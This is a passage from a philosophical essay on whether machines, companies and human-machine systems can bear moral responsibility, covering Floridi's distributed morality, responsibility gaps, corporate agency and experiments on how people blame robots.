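In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) argues that good and evil can arise from a combination of actions by people, machines or both, when each action is morally neutral or negligible by itself. He calls this distributed morality and introduces it by analogy with knowledge. If one person knows only that a car is in the garage or Jill has it, and another knows only that it is not in the garage, neither knows that Jill has the car, but it follows from what they know between them.

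On his account, most actions fall below the threshold for making a moral difference. A motorist who speeds and hits nobody has relied on everyone else to compensate for the risk, which they could not do if enough people sped. Small contributions can also add up to something good. The Co-operative Bank in Britain offered credit cards linked to charities, and gave the chosen charity 25p for every £100 spent, along with payments for opening and using an account. Paying for groceries with such a card has little moral significance on its own, but between 1994 and 2007 the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million for it.

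Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that traditional ethics overlooks these cases because it concentrates on what people intend. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a third, it does not follow that they meant to cause it. If they didn't, anyone who blames people only for what they intended will find nobody to blame for it.

In an invented example, a chemical plant cools its reactor well beyond what is necessary. Twelve engineers and eight energy-saving programs can each reduce this safety margin. One night, each of the twenty trims it by 1 percentage point, and all the cuts take effect together. The plant can safely lose up to 14 points, but a loss of 15 or more causes a leak that injures a worker. The cuts total 20 points, so the reactor leaks.

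No single cut was enough to cause the leak, and none was necessary, because the loss would still have been 19 points without it. At least six of the twenty would have had to hold back to keep the loss to 14.

According to Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, philosophers since Aristotle have held that responsible agents must be aware of what they are doing and in control of it. Each engineer knew that she was trimming the margin by one point, which the plant's manual allowed, but she did not know that nineteen others were doing the same. She controlled her own cut but could not have prevented the leak. None of the twelve engineers therefore meets either condition for responsibility for the leak. The eight programs also fail both conditions, whether or not machines have minds, because they had no data about the other cuts and no way to stop them.

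The result is a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. The gap does not depend on machines, since twenty engineers would have left the same one. It would also remain if the programs turned out to be moral agents, because they would have the same excuse as the engineers.

The engineer's ignorance does not excuse her if a careful engineer would have asked who else could trim the margin. In that case, her fault is that she failed to ask, and she would have been equally at fault on a night when only ten others trimmed it and nothing leaked.

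The twenty come closer to meeting the conditions as a group. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have known the total, and any six of them could have prevented the leak. This is the best reason to think that a whole system can be responsible when none of its parts is. But these twenty had no way to pool what they knew, so the group was no more able to act on the total than its members were. An organised group agent, such as a company with a shared log and someone to read it, is a better candidate for responsibility. Even that may not be enough with learning systems, which, as Hakli and Mäkelä point out, can behave in ways that no collection of people could have foreseen or controlled.

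### Full responsibility for every contributor

Floridi would close the gap by holding all twenty contributors fully responsible. His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the good or evil outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, whatever it intended.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory.

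The third step is only a default, so an agent can escape responsibility by showing that it took no part in the interactions that led to the outcome. The model for this is strict liability in law, under which the keeper of an animal, for example, may have to pay for damage the animal does even if the keeper was not careless.

Floridi calls the third step back propagation, after a method for training neural networks that calculates how much a slight change to each connection would alter the network's error and adjusts the connections accordingly. The comparison is loose. A slight change to any one cut at the plant would not have affected the leak, so the literal method would assign no responsibility to any contributor, while Floridi's rule assigns full responsibility to each.

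Two Dutch court cases illustrate when the default applies and when it does not. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held each of three cyclists entirely responsible for breaking this rule, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. Another rule allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth joined them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the violation.

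The verdict on the plant depends on what the contributors could see and do:

| Version of the example | Knowledge and control conditions | Floridi's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All cuts take effect at once, and nobody knows of the others | Nobody is responsible for the leak | All twenty are fully responsible |
| The cuts come one at a time, and everyone can see the total and the limit | Whoever makes the fifteenth cut is responsible | The first fifteen are responsible by default, but perhaps only the fifteenth, as with the fourth boat |
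| Everyone knows that all twenty plan to cut, and each can withdraw | Each knows enough, but nobody alone could prevent the leak | All twenty are fully responsible |

If a program makes the fifteenth cut in the second version, it is responsible only if it meets the knowledge and control conditions and is also the kind of thing that can be responsible. Floridi's rule does not establish whether a program is that kind of thing, unless "responsible" means something weaker than deserving blame.

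The first version is harder for the rule than either Dutch case, because in both Dutch cases at least one person could have corrected the problem alone. Floridi suggests that one might adjust each agent's responsibility to its ability to avoid the outcome. No contributor at the plant could have avoided the outcome alone, so this adjustment would bring the gap back.

Floridi accepts that his rule can seem unfair. He says that some cases are tragic, and people are responsible for what they could not have prevented. In other cases, a public announcement reduces the unfairness. If the plant's managers announce that everyone who contributes to a leak will answer for it, each engineer has a reason to find out the total. She also has a reason to hold back even if she expects the others to go ahead, since only those who took part will have to answer. The disadvantage is that all twenty may hold back,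 although fourteen could have saved energy safely. Floridi acknowledges that his rule could make people too cautious.

The rule is therefore a promising way to prevent leaks, but it does not show that an engineer who knew nothing of the other cuts deserves blame for the leak that has already happened. Floridi says that the purpose lies in preventing evil and fostering good, "not in blaming or punishing agents", but he also describes the agents who caused an outcome as "blameable", which fits badly with his earlier remark that it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent. The rule is more plausible if being responsible means having to answer for an outcome and help correct it. Defenders of no-go arguments can accept that people share responsibility in this sense, and that engineers should correct the programs too. Floridi also assigns responsibility to the individual agents rather than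 the network, so his rule does not imply that the network is a moral agent.

### Agents that extend beyond a person

Hanson argues that whole systems can be responsible. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, he argues, the agent is the student together with the database, the hardware and the software, because all the participants an action requires, human and nonhuman, make up the agent. He assigns responsibility to this "extended agency" as a whole, not specifically to any of its parts, and thinks it unwise at present to claim that any machine is responsible in its own right.

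However, an action can require things that are not part of the agent. A murder requires a victim, for example, but the victim is not part of the agent who commits it. Hanson's point that tools change people is better. A man with a gun is far more dangerous than the same man without one, so it is misleading to say that people kill people and guns do not. This is a good reason to restrict guns, but it is compatible with the ordinary view that the man alone is the killer.

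Hanson answers the objection that nobody punishes machines by arguing that courts decide whether a defendant is guilty before they consider punishment, so being open to punishment cannot be a test of responsibility. But a court can also ask whether a defendant is fit to stand trial, which depends on the defendant's capacities. Hanson adds that some punishments are directed at a combination of a person and a thing, as when parents take a toy away from a child or a court suspends a driver's licence. But a suspended driver may not drive any other car, while other people may still drive hers, so the penalty applies only to the driver.

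Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, writes in a 2008 article on ultrasound scans in pregnancy that "moral agency is distributed over both humans and technological artifacts", a sentence that Hanson quotes with approval. A scan may reveal an abnormality and so give parents a decision they would otherwise never have faced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites Verbeek and the French sociologist Bruno Latour for the general point that artefacts affect which decisions people make and how they make them. Latour treats people and things equally as agents. According to Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), Verbeek rejects that symmetry.

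If Verbeek means only that the scanner helps explain what the parents decide, few people would disagree, but none of the three claims follows. A friend who raises an awkward question may shape a decision just as much without making it. If he means that the parents and the scanner decide together, he needs to say what the scanner contributes beyond changing what the parents know and how they see their situation.

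In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a collective agent (A+E), in which two agents work together, from an extended agent (A[E]), in which the device E is not autonomous but becomes part of how the person A thinks. They adopt three conditions for moral agency: a moral agent can choose freely, can deliberate in light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on that deliberation. They then imagine devices that determine whether a person meets these conditions.

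Mari, for example, has such a severe personality disorder that she cannot make free choices when her emotions are strong. A shirt with built-in AI helps her control her impulses, so she becomes a moral agent in situations where she was not one before. Riku wants to respond to other people's feelings but cannot recognise them, and a helmet that reads faces and voices lets him deliberate about them. Reko, by contrast, starts as a moral agent and uses an app to organise his busy life. In time the app takes over his decisions so thoroughly that he no longer makes them freely.

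Telakivi and colleagues suggest that Mari's shirt is part of a moral agent, whereas Reko's app is outside him and suppresses his agency. They reason that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to that agent. But this makes a device part of a person only while it does her good, and harmful things can also be inside the person they harm, as when a brain tumour suppresses someone's agency.

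Wherever the boundary lies, Mari's case gives good support to the claim that a system of a person and a machine can be a moral agent. It doesn't support the claim that the machine itself is a moral agent, and the shirt shares none of the blame if Mari does something wrong. An individualist can accept all this by counting what the shirt does among Mari's own capacities.

### Giving the machine a share

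Other distributed accounts include the machine among those who deserve credit or blame. In 2006, the philosopher John Sullins considered an analogy with guide dogs, without fully endorsing it. *Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) describes the analogy this way: people credit a guide dog's good work to both its trainer and the dog. By analogy, a robot that can reason and act on its reasons should perhaps share responsibility with its programmers and users.

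Balogh replies that the dog deserves a share but the robot does not, because dogs have natures of their own that trainers can only shape, whereas people design all of a robot's behaviour. This version of the argument from design gives dogs too much credit. A river also has tendencies of its own before engineers divert it, but that does not make it responsible for a flood. Praise for guide dogs is also weak evidence because, as Hanson notes, owners constantly praise and scold their pets without thinking them morally responsible.

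Another argument for the same conclusion uses hybrid agents, which are group agents that include both people and machines. Hakli and Mäkelä attribute to Christian Neuhäuser the view that such a group could meet the conditions for moral agency, and that a relatively autonomous machine within it would then bear some responsibility for its part in what the group did. They object that if robots cannot be moral agents, as their own argument from history is meant to show, then robots cannot be partly responsible either.

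The objection is sound, because an agent must meet the same conditions to be partly responsible as to be fully responsible. If a baby is not the sort of being that can be responsible for a fire, it is not one-tenth responsible for it. So a machine is not responsible just because it belongs to a responsible group. The objection leaves open whether the group itself is responsible, which Hakli and Mäkelä argue against separately. They also cite Hanson as someone who holds machines partly responsible, but he assigns responsibility to the whole, so this objection does not refute his view.

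Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, assumes that moral agency comes in degrees rather than being all or nothing, and that some machines could have a minimal kind. She asks how large their share of responsibility should be. When an adult and a child do something together, we hold the adult more responsible because the adult can foresee more, intervene more often and choose from more options. A machine may sometimes surpass its user in these respects, since it can process data faster and the user often cannot predict what it will do.

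In Strasser's main example, a driving assistance system replaces the instructor in a driving lesson. A human instructor would bear more responsibility than the learner, because she could handle situations that the learner could not. Strasser suspects that the system's abilities would justify a similar verdict, although in present practice every machine is treated as a tool and only people can be responsible. She restricts this to cases where both the person and the machine can intervene. If the person has complete control, the machine is a tool and can be responsible only in the sense of causing something. If the person merely starts the machine, the two interact too little to share responsibility.

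An airbag reacts faster than any driver, but nobody holds it partly responsible for an accident. Strasser could answer that an airbag lacks even minimal moral agency, but then her conclusion depends on assuming that some machines have it. Foresight and speed help determine how much influence each party had, but this affects their shares of blame only if both can deserve blame. A user's excuse also doesn't make the machine responsible. Strasser accepts this about tools, and the same reasoning applies to any machine whose moral agency is still in question.

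She answers the familiar objection that nobody can punish a machine by suggesting that such machines might carry liability insurance as a temporary solution. This would help victims, but insurance can pay out whether or not anyone is to blame, so it would leave the machine's responsibility as doubtful as before.

### Moral factors

Brey agrees that artefacts have important moral roles but does not think this makes them agents. He uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A speed bump and a pothole may slow traffic equally well, but the speed bump is an intentional moral factor, because somebody put it there to slow traffic, while the pothole is an accidental one. People can be moral factors too, but only people bear responsibility.

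Brey proposes a "structural ethics" that would study whole networks of people and things, alongside the ordinary ethics of individuals. To judge whether a surveillance camera system protects privacy, for instance, one would examine the software, the operators, the rules they follow, and who can enter the monitoring room. An investigator using this approach at the chemical plant would list the twenty cuts, the manual that allowed them, and the lack of a shared log as negative moral factors. She could recommend most of the repairs that Floridi's rule is meant to encourage without calling the uninformed engineers responsible for the leak.

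Brey's argument is practical. He thinks a good concept draws attention to something important without obscuring something else important. Calling a speed bump an agent obscures the difference between things, which we can only rebuild or remove, and people, whom we can also reason with. This is convincing for speed bumps but less convincing for chatbots, since users can now argue with them. For machines that could deliberate about morality, Brey relies on the familiar claims that they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain, and he suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents".

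His argument therefore defeats the claim that a machine is a moral agent merely because it plays a part in a network with moral effects. He gives no separate argument that a whole network could never be a moral agent, although his requirement that agents have beliefs and intentions would exclude most networks. He does not object to shared responsibility as long as only people share it.

Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Agency without Responsibility?*, criticise Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek on similar grounds. They would reserve "moral agent" and "moral agency" for human beings and use other words for what computers cause. Neither a machine nor a combination of people and machines would then count as a moral agent, though people could still share responsibility. Their proposal would prevent some confusion, but a decision about how to use a word cannot show that no machine could ever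 act for moral reasons or deserve blame.

### The responsibility sink

Critics also worry that spreading agency across people and machines lets people shift blame onto the machines. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. Suppose a public office wrongly stops somebody's benefits, and the staff say that the AI made the decision. If everyone accepts this, nobody will look for the official who bought a system that the staff could not check.

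A machine could be responsible for an act without making the people involved any less responsible. If two people plan a murder and carry it out together, both are fully guilty, and a third accomplice would not make them less so. Balogh fears that someone might hijack a spouse's self-driving car, use it to kill the spouse for the life insurance, and evade punishment because the car seemed to be responsible. The killer would be guilty even if the car were a moral agent. The danger is that people may treat blame as something they can pass on, rightly or not.

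Neither the danger of a sink nor the similar worry that Johnson and Véliz raise shows that any of the three claims is false. A sink can also form without anyone thinking a machine is a moral agent. An organisation can protect a negligent manager by blaming "the system" for a disaster just as well as by blaming the computer.

Schmitz and Bryson also argue directly that machines cannot be moral agents. Public offices depend on staff who respond reliably to rewards and penalties, and a moral agent, as they define it, must be open to such influence. People cannot switch off their fear of losing their jobs or liberty, but an operator could delete whatever made a machine averse to a penalty, perhaps in an instant. This is a good reason not to make a machine a public official, but it is less convincing as a general argument about moral agency, because a fanatic who welcomes every penalty can still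 deserve blame.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that sinks result from design decisions, so institutions can avoid them. They recommend that public bodies keep clear and just lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify the work of the AI systems they use, and introduce AI only where it does not undermine the institution's legitimacy or long-term stability. Staff can often verify a system's work without understanding its internal processes. For example, if a system marks where two documents disagree, an official can check by reading them. Schmitz and Bryson also cite researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a machine they were supposed to oversee but could not actually steer. Naming someone as responsible is not enough if she lacks the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.

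The chemical plant's managers could follow this advice by installing a log that records every cut before it takes effect and an alarm that sounds when the total reaches 12 points. They could also give the engineer on duty the authority to block further cuts. If she heard the alarm, understood it and did nothing, she would be to blame for the leak, whether or not any of the programs was a moral agent.

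## Comparison with companies, psychopaths, children and animals

Many people would blame the company that owns the chemical plant for the leak, even though the company feels nothing. If they are right, the programs' lack of feeling does not excuse them either, unless some further difference explains why it matters for programs and not for companies.

Any no-go argument can face the same test:

1. Take the condition that, according to the argument, a moral agent must meet.
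2. Apply it to beings other than machines whose status people have already debated.
3. Ask whether the resulting verdicts are acceptable.
4. If they are not, give up either the condition or the opinion that conflicts with it.

A counterexample to a proposed requirement for moral agency must be a moral agent that doesn't meet it. Dogs are conscious but aren't moral agents, which is consistent with the view that moral agency requires consciousness, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Ordinary adults provide few counterexamples because they meet nearly every condition that anyone has proposed. The informative cases are those whose moral agency is disputed, and someone defending a condition can often keep it by denying that they are moral agents.

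### Companies as agents

The best-developed comparison is with companies. List (2021) argues in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* that companies and AI systems are both goal-directed agents distinct from any human being, and that both could be morally responsible under the right conditions.

List first asks whether a company is an agent at all, or whether "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is just shorthand for what its managers intend. For List, an agent represents how things are, has aims, and can act on those aims in light of its representations. He argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us a provisional reason to believe that they are agents. The argument doesn't extend to every group. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent doesn't help explain what they do, and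 when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

List and his co-author Philip Pettit also appeal to formal results about voting, which show that a group's view on a question need not match what its members think about that question. Suppose a ferry company's rule is that a ship may sail only if the crew is rested, the doors are shut and the weather is fit. Three directors vote on each condition:

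| | Crew rested | Doors shut | Weather fit | Safe to sail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The directors vote two to one that each condition is met, so the company concludes that the ship is safe, although no director thinks so. If the company also decided the last column by majority vote, it would contradict itself by holding that the ship met every condition and was still unsafe.

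This makes it hard to treat the company's judgement as shorthand for its directors' judgements. The directors can still be blamed if the ship sinks, because all three accepted a procedure that let a majority override a doubt about safety. Any of them could have argued that one serious doubt should keep a ship in port.

### Fitness to be held responsible

Real disasters have persuaded many philosophers that companies can be responsible. In 1987 the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Pettit thinks we should hold the company itself responsible.

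A gap alone cannot justify this. As List points out, a hurricane may do great damage for which hardly anyone is responsible, and it does not follow that the hurricane is. The company must also be the right sort of thing. In their joint work, List and Pettit set three conditions:

1. The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options.
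3. It has the control that it needs to choose between them.

List's 2021 version adds that the agent must respond appropriately to its own judgements. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions. Many have ethics committees and compliance departments, and an outsider can challenge a company's policy with reasons and get reasons back. Pettit calls such agents "conversable". A dog is not conversable, because we can influence it but cannot give it a moral argument.

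List then applies the same conditions to AI. He did not think the systems of 2021 met them, but he sees no reason in principle why a system running on electronic hardware could not. He describes companies as AI systems that run on social hardware, so corporate responsibility would already be an example of AI responsibility. This conclusion needs more argument, because a company's social hardware consists of people who understood right and wrong before they joined.

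Machines may be more independent of people than companies are in one respect. The thoughts and actions of a board's members determine what it decides, whereas a machine's designers only help to cause what it decides, much as parents help to cause what their adult children are like. Courtenage concluded the opposite, that a company escapes total manipulation by its designers because it has members, which a machine lacks. Whether a designer's influence matters at all depends on a wider dispute. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* describes it as a dispute between structuralists, who look only at an agent's psychology at the time it acts, and historicists, who also look at how the agent came to have that psychology.

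List argues that managers who carry out a harmful decision, owners who authorise it and founders who design the organisation can all still be responsible for their own part, as can a machine's operators, owners and designers. He would permit AI systems to act autonomously in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or somebody has taken full responsibility for them.

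### Institutional and synthetic agents

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, compares machines with states as well as companies and is more cautious than List. For her, an institution is a moral agent if it has:

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
- a way of making decisions that can commit it to policies its members individually oppose, and of reflecting on its reasons;
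- the means to carry out its decisions;
- continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit.

Most states and multinational companies qualify. The G7 and temporary military coalitions do not, because they have no formal structure for deciding as one body.

Erskine uses the term "synthetic moral agent" for a machine that would qualify as a moral agent. She thinks the main obstacle is autonomy. The Phalanx, a naval weapon, can find, track and fire on targets without human help, but it only reacts as its programmers intended. A synthetic moral agent would need "reflexive" autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the code that governs it and to act on reasons of its own. Erskine holds that no existing machine has this, and she takes no position on whether one ever could.

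Whether Erskine's condition is fair to machines depends on what "code" means. If it means a machine's lowest-level instructions, Erskine asks more of machines than of people, who can revise their plans, habits and values but cannot rewrite the workings of their brains. If it means the machine's goals and policies, the condition is fairer. A company can then meet it by changing its articles, though only when people inside the company vote for the change.

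The people inside a company also affect how others should treat it. Erskine holds that neither institutions nor synthetic agents are moral patients, but institutions have members who are, so sanctions against a guilty state may hurt its citizens. She also doubts that a synthetic moral agent would recognise the same duties we do. She says we find a duty to reduce suffering compelling because we know what pain is like. An institution can draw on its members' knowledge of pain, which a machine would lack.

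### What conscious members contribute

Companies count against the consciousness requirement only if having conscious members makes no difference. List considers the objection that a company responds to reasons only because its members do. He answers that this doesn't matter, because a company and a machine can both be conversable even if different mechanisms make them so.

List's answer works if responding to reasons is purely a matter of function. Véliz denies this because she thinks reasons matter only to a being that can feel. She could reply that when a company takes a reason seriously, somebody in it does so on the company's behalf.

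The ferry vote somewhat challenges this view, because the company concluded that the ship was safe when no director, and so no conscious being, believed it. But each director who voted would mind if the passengers drowned. Véliz could therefore say that a company's decisions must depend on people who care about what is at stake, even if none of them believes the conclusion.

If the company replaced its directors and staff one at a time with software that voted as they would have, then on this view it would at some point stop being a moral agent, even though its decisions and published reasons stayed the same. The view is coherent, but it replaces the original requirement with a weaker one, that a moral agent must either be conscious or have conscious members who play the right part in its decisions. The weaker requirement still excludes a machine acting alone, but it could admit some hybrid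 agents. Its defenders also need to explain how one being can meet a requirement of moral agency through the feelings of others.

### Denying that companies are moral agents

Other philosophers avoid the problem by denying that companies are moral agents. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that a core argument for corporate agency rests on a mistake deriving from the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A crowd can fill a stadium although no single person in it does, and we would not conclude that something besides the people fills the stadium. An opponent of corporate agency can likewise deny that something besides the employees must have caused a disaster that no single employee caused.

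Velasquez also thinks that people who say companies act intentionally misunderstand how intentions cause actions and how "as-if" intentions differ from real ones. A thermostat, for example, behaves as if it wanted the room to be warmer. When a clerk stamps a form for her employer, her own intention moves her hand. The company's intention to approve the form may be just a useful way of describing what she and her colleagues do.

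List would answer that the usefulness is evidence of agency, since we best explain what companies do by treating them as agents. But we also explain many of a chess program's moves by saying that it wants to protect its queen, and few people infer that it can be guilty of anything. Explanatory success is stronger evidence that companies have aims, as List claims, than that they can deserve blame, for which he needs the further conditions.

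David Rönnegard, another critic, accepts Velasquez's objections but thinks there is a shorter argument. He argues that moral agency requires autonomy and that companies cannot have autonomous intentions. Hakli and Mäkelä exclude both groups and robots for a similar reason.

Some people who want to hold companies responsible are unhappy with the arguments that companies are moral agents. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that corporate moral agency too often comes down to "attenuated fictions, poor analogies, and obvious instrumentalism". If companies are called moral agents only because society needs someone to hold responsible, the comparison shows at most that calling machines moral agents could also be a useful fiction.

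Bhargava and Velasquez argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that companies and AI agents differ in ways that make corporate responsibility the wrong model for AI. A philosopher could accept this and still think that companies are moral agents, for example because of what their members contribute.

### Psychopaths and empathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical signs include shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. Psychopaths seem to know the moral rules without feeling much for the people the rules protect, which makes them a natural comparison with machines.

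Semler discusses two philosophers who draw opposite lessons about empathy. In 2002 Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people lack it but can still deliberate and judge morally. In 2014 Elisa Aaltola distinguished cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, which involves feeling it too. On the account Semler reports, autistic people are low in cognitive and high in affective empathy, while psychopaths are the reverse, though individuals in both groups vary a great deal. If autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths are not, moral agency seems to require affective empathy.

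Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents, as many people are, who understand what morality requires but choose to ignore it or lack the motivation to comply. Or they may not be moral agents for a different reason, which is that they have many difficulties governing themselves rationally. Someone who cannot learn from failure or keep to a plan may respond poorly to reasons of every kind, including his own interests.

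This is enough to defeat Aaltola's inference, because comparing two groups that differ in several ways cannot establish which difference matters. But it does not show that moral agency is possible without affective empathy. Showing that would require a moral agent with no affective empathy at all, not just low affective empathy, and Semler accepts that nobody knows of one.

Psychopaths are also conscious. They feel pain and boredom, and they can want things for themselves. So even if they are moral agents, they are not counterexamples to Véliz's view, which requires only a capacity for pleasure and pain, or to Sparrow's argument that responsible agents must be able to suffer.

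Psychopaths cause more difficulty for Rodogno, who thinks that nobody can grasp what "wrong" means without feeling moral emotions. Consider a man who has never felt guilt and spends months defrauding his elderly clients. He hides the fraud and can explain exactly why his clients would be outraged. If he has never felt any other moral emotion either, Rodogno's view implies that he does not know the fraud is wrong. Most people would find this too generous to him.

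Rodogno could reply that the man knows only what other people call wrong. Semler suggests a test for this when she says that having moral concepts plausibly involves being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. If the man sees no difference between robbing a client and wearing pyjamas to the office, apart from the penalty, he may well lack the concept. If he can explain why robbery would still be wrong in a place where everyone permitted it, Rodogno has little basis for denying that he has the concept, except that he lacks the emotion. We could fairly ask a machine the same questions.

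### Ten-year-olds and dogs

Children show that moral agency need not be all or nothing. Semler points out that a toddler can act but does not yet have moral concepts. A ten-year-old has many of them. If she breaks a neighbour's window and blames her brother, she knows that she is lying and that he will suffer for it, and she can apologise. But she may have no idea how much harm she could do by repeating what a friend told her about his mother's illness.

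The child is therefore a partial agent in two ways. She is responsible for some kinds of acts and not others, depending on what she understands. Even when she understands, we usually blame her less than we would an adult, because she finds it harder to resist an impulse or stand up to her friends.

Parents sometimes hold a child responsible for slightly more than she can yet manage, in the hope that she will grow into it. List and Pettit defend a similar "developmental rationale" for treating groups as responsible before they fully are. This only makes sense if the treatment is likely to help. For example, a company that pays a fine may reform its procedures. Whether blame could similarly improve a machine depends on whether the machine learns from the blame or its engineers do.

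Dogs also meet only some of the conditions for moral agency, though different ones. A dog that takes a sausage from the table is conscious, wants the sausage, and has perhaps learned that taking it leads to trouble. If he cowers when his owner comes in, she may think he feels guilty, though he may be responding only to her voice. He cannot ask whether the rule is fair, or explain that he thought the sausage was his. List and Semler both deny that animals are moral agents, and the dog's case suggests that consciousness would not be enough to make a machine one.

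The ten-year-old has everything an adult moral agent has, but less of it, while the dog has only some of what a moral agent needs and none of the rest. A language-model agent (a language model with tools that let it, for example, send emails or edit files) is uneven like the dog, but in the opposite way. It can discuss whether a rule is fair more fluently than most ten-year-olds, but many people doubt that it wants or feels anything. It is therefore misleading to ask how far such a system has developed from childhood towards adulthood, because the question implies that it only needs more of what it already has.

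### The cases side by side

In the table below, "self-given aims" are aims that a being can examine and revise for itself, wherever they came from. "Openness to blame" means some kind of blame would be a fitting response to the being's wrongs, even if punishment would not. "Moral competence" is the ability to recognise moral reasons, weigh them and act on them.

| | Consciousness | Self-given aims | Openness to blame | Moral competence |
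|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Psychopath | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Company | No, but its members are conscious | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Ten-year-old | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dog | Yes | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent | Disputed, widely doubted | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Among these cases, only companies could refute the claim that moral agency requires consciousness, because all the others that are plausibly moral agents are conscious. Psychopaths are a test of narrower claims about guilt and empathy. None of these cases is clearly both open to blame and morally competent while lacking aims it has set for itself, so the comparison does little to show that a moral agent doesn't need such aims.

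### Two ways to resolve a mismatch

The company creates a conflict among three claims:

1. A moral agent must itself be conscious.
2. Companies are not conscious.
3. Some companies are moral agents.

It cannot all be true that moral agency requires consciousness, that companies are moral agents, and that companies are not conscious. Few people would give up the third claim. List supports it with neuroscientific theories on which consciousness needs the kind of tightly integrated information processing found in a mammal's brain but in no existing company. The remaining options are to drop the consciousness requirement, which could allow machines to be moral agents, or to deny that companies are moral agents.

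Giving up the requirement would remove one barrier for machines, but they would still have to meet conditions like List's, so it would not make any existing machine a moral agent. The best reason to give it up would be a case in which a company could have recognised and avoided a wrong, but every one of its members had a complete excuse, so that only the company was left to blame. One would also have to show that the members' feelings played no essential part in the company's ability to recognise the wrong. The ferry vote comes close to such a case but falls short because the directors could have changed the procedure.

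A philosopher who instead excludes companies must explain what people mean when they blame a company. She might say that "the company is to blame" means that some of its people are to blame and that the company must pay compensation and change how it works. If this covers everything worth keeping, nothing is lost by denying that the company itself is guilty. She could also appeal to Strawson's account of blame as a response to another's attitudes, and argue that only beings with feelings can have the relevant attitudes. But if companies are excluded, there will be some disasters for which nobody deserves as much blame as the harm seems to call for.

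Excluding companies is a less serious problem for the consciousness requirement than it looks if the wish to blame them has another source. Companies have names, spokespeople and money, and victims need compensation, so people would probably want to blame companies even if they were not moral agents. The intuition that companies are guilty is therefore too weak to refute the requirement, and someone who already has good reasons to accept it can reasonably exclude companies.

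But then she should stop saying that companies deserve blame in the same sense in which she says machines don't. If she wants to keep blaming the chemical company and excusing its programs, she has to explain what the conscious people in the company add to its decisions. Her explanation will also determine what she should say about a company that has handed most of those decisions to software.

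## Experiments on whom people blame when a machine does harm

Defenders of no-go arguments often rely on the intuition that it would be absurd to blame a machine. If most people shared this intuition, they would blame a harmful robot no more than they would blame a falling rock. Psychologists and philosophers have been testing whether people respond this way since 2015, mostly by asking them online to read a short invented story, called a vignette, and rate how much blame the characters deserve.

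### The same act by a person and by a machine

The simplest design changes only who acts in the story. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) used it in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, which they call the first comparison of people's moral judgements about humans and robots. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that is about to kill four miners. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants judged whether the choice was permissible, whether it was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved. They expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man if it let the train run on. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that both American and Japanese participants blamed a robot more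 than a human for failing to act.

If people found it absurd to blame a robot, they would be unlikely to blame it more than a man. But the extra blame does not show that they grant the robot higher moral standing. They may excuse the man because few people could bring themselves to kill a stranger, and think a robot has no such excuse.

People may judge machines that only give advice in the same way. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) compared human and robot advisers who recommended acting or not acting. When the advice was not to act, the average blame was 5.26 for the robot and 3.39 for the human, an estimated gap of 0.56 standard deviations (95% interval 0.24 to 0.88). When the advice was to act, the averages were 4.16 and 3.30, an estimated gap of 0.26 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Overall, the evidence that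 people blamed robot advisers more was very strong, but the evidence on whether the gap depended on the advice was inconclusive.

The difference may disappear outside such dilemmas. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and the size of this gap did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine. This suggests that people give the mine robot extra blame because they expect a different choice from it, not because they are harsher on machines in general.

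### An employee, a company and a robot

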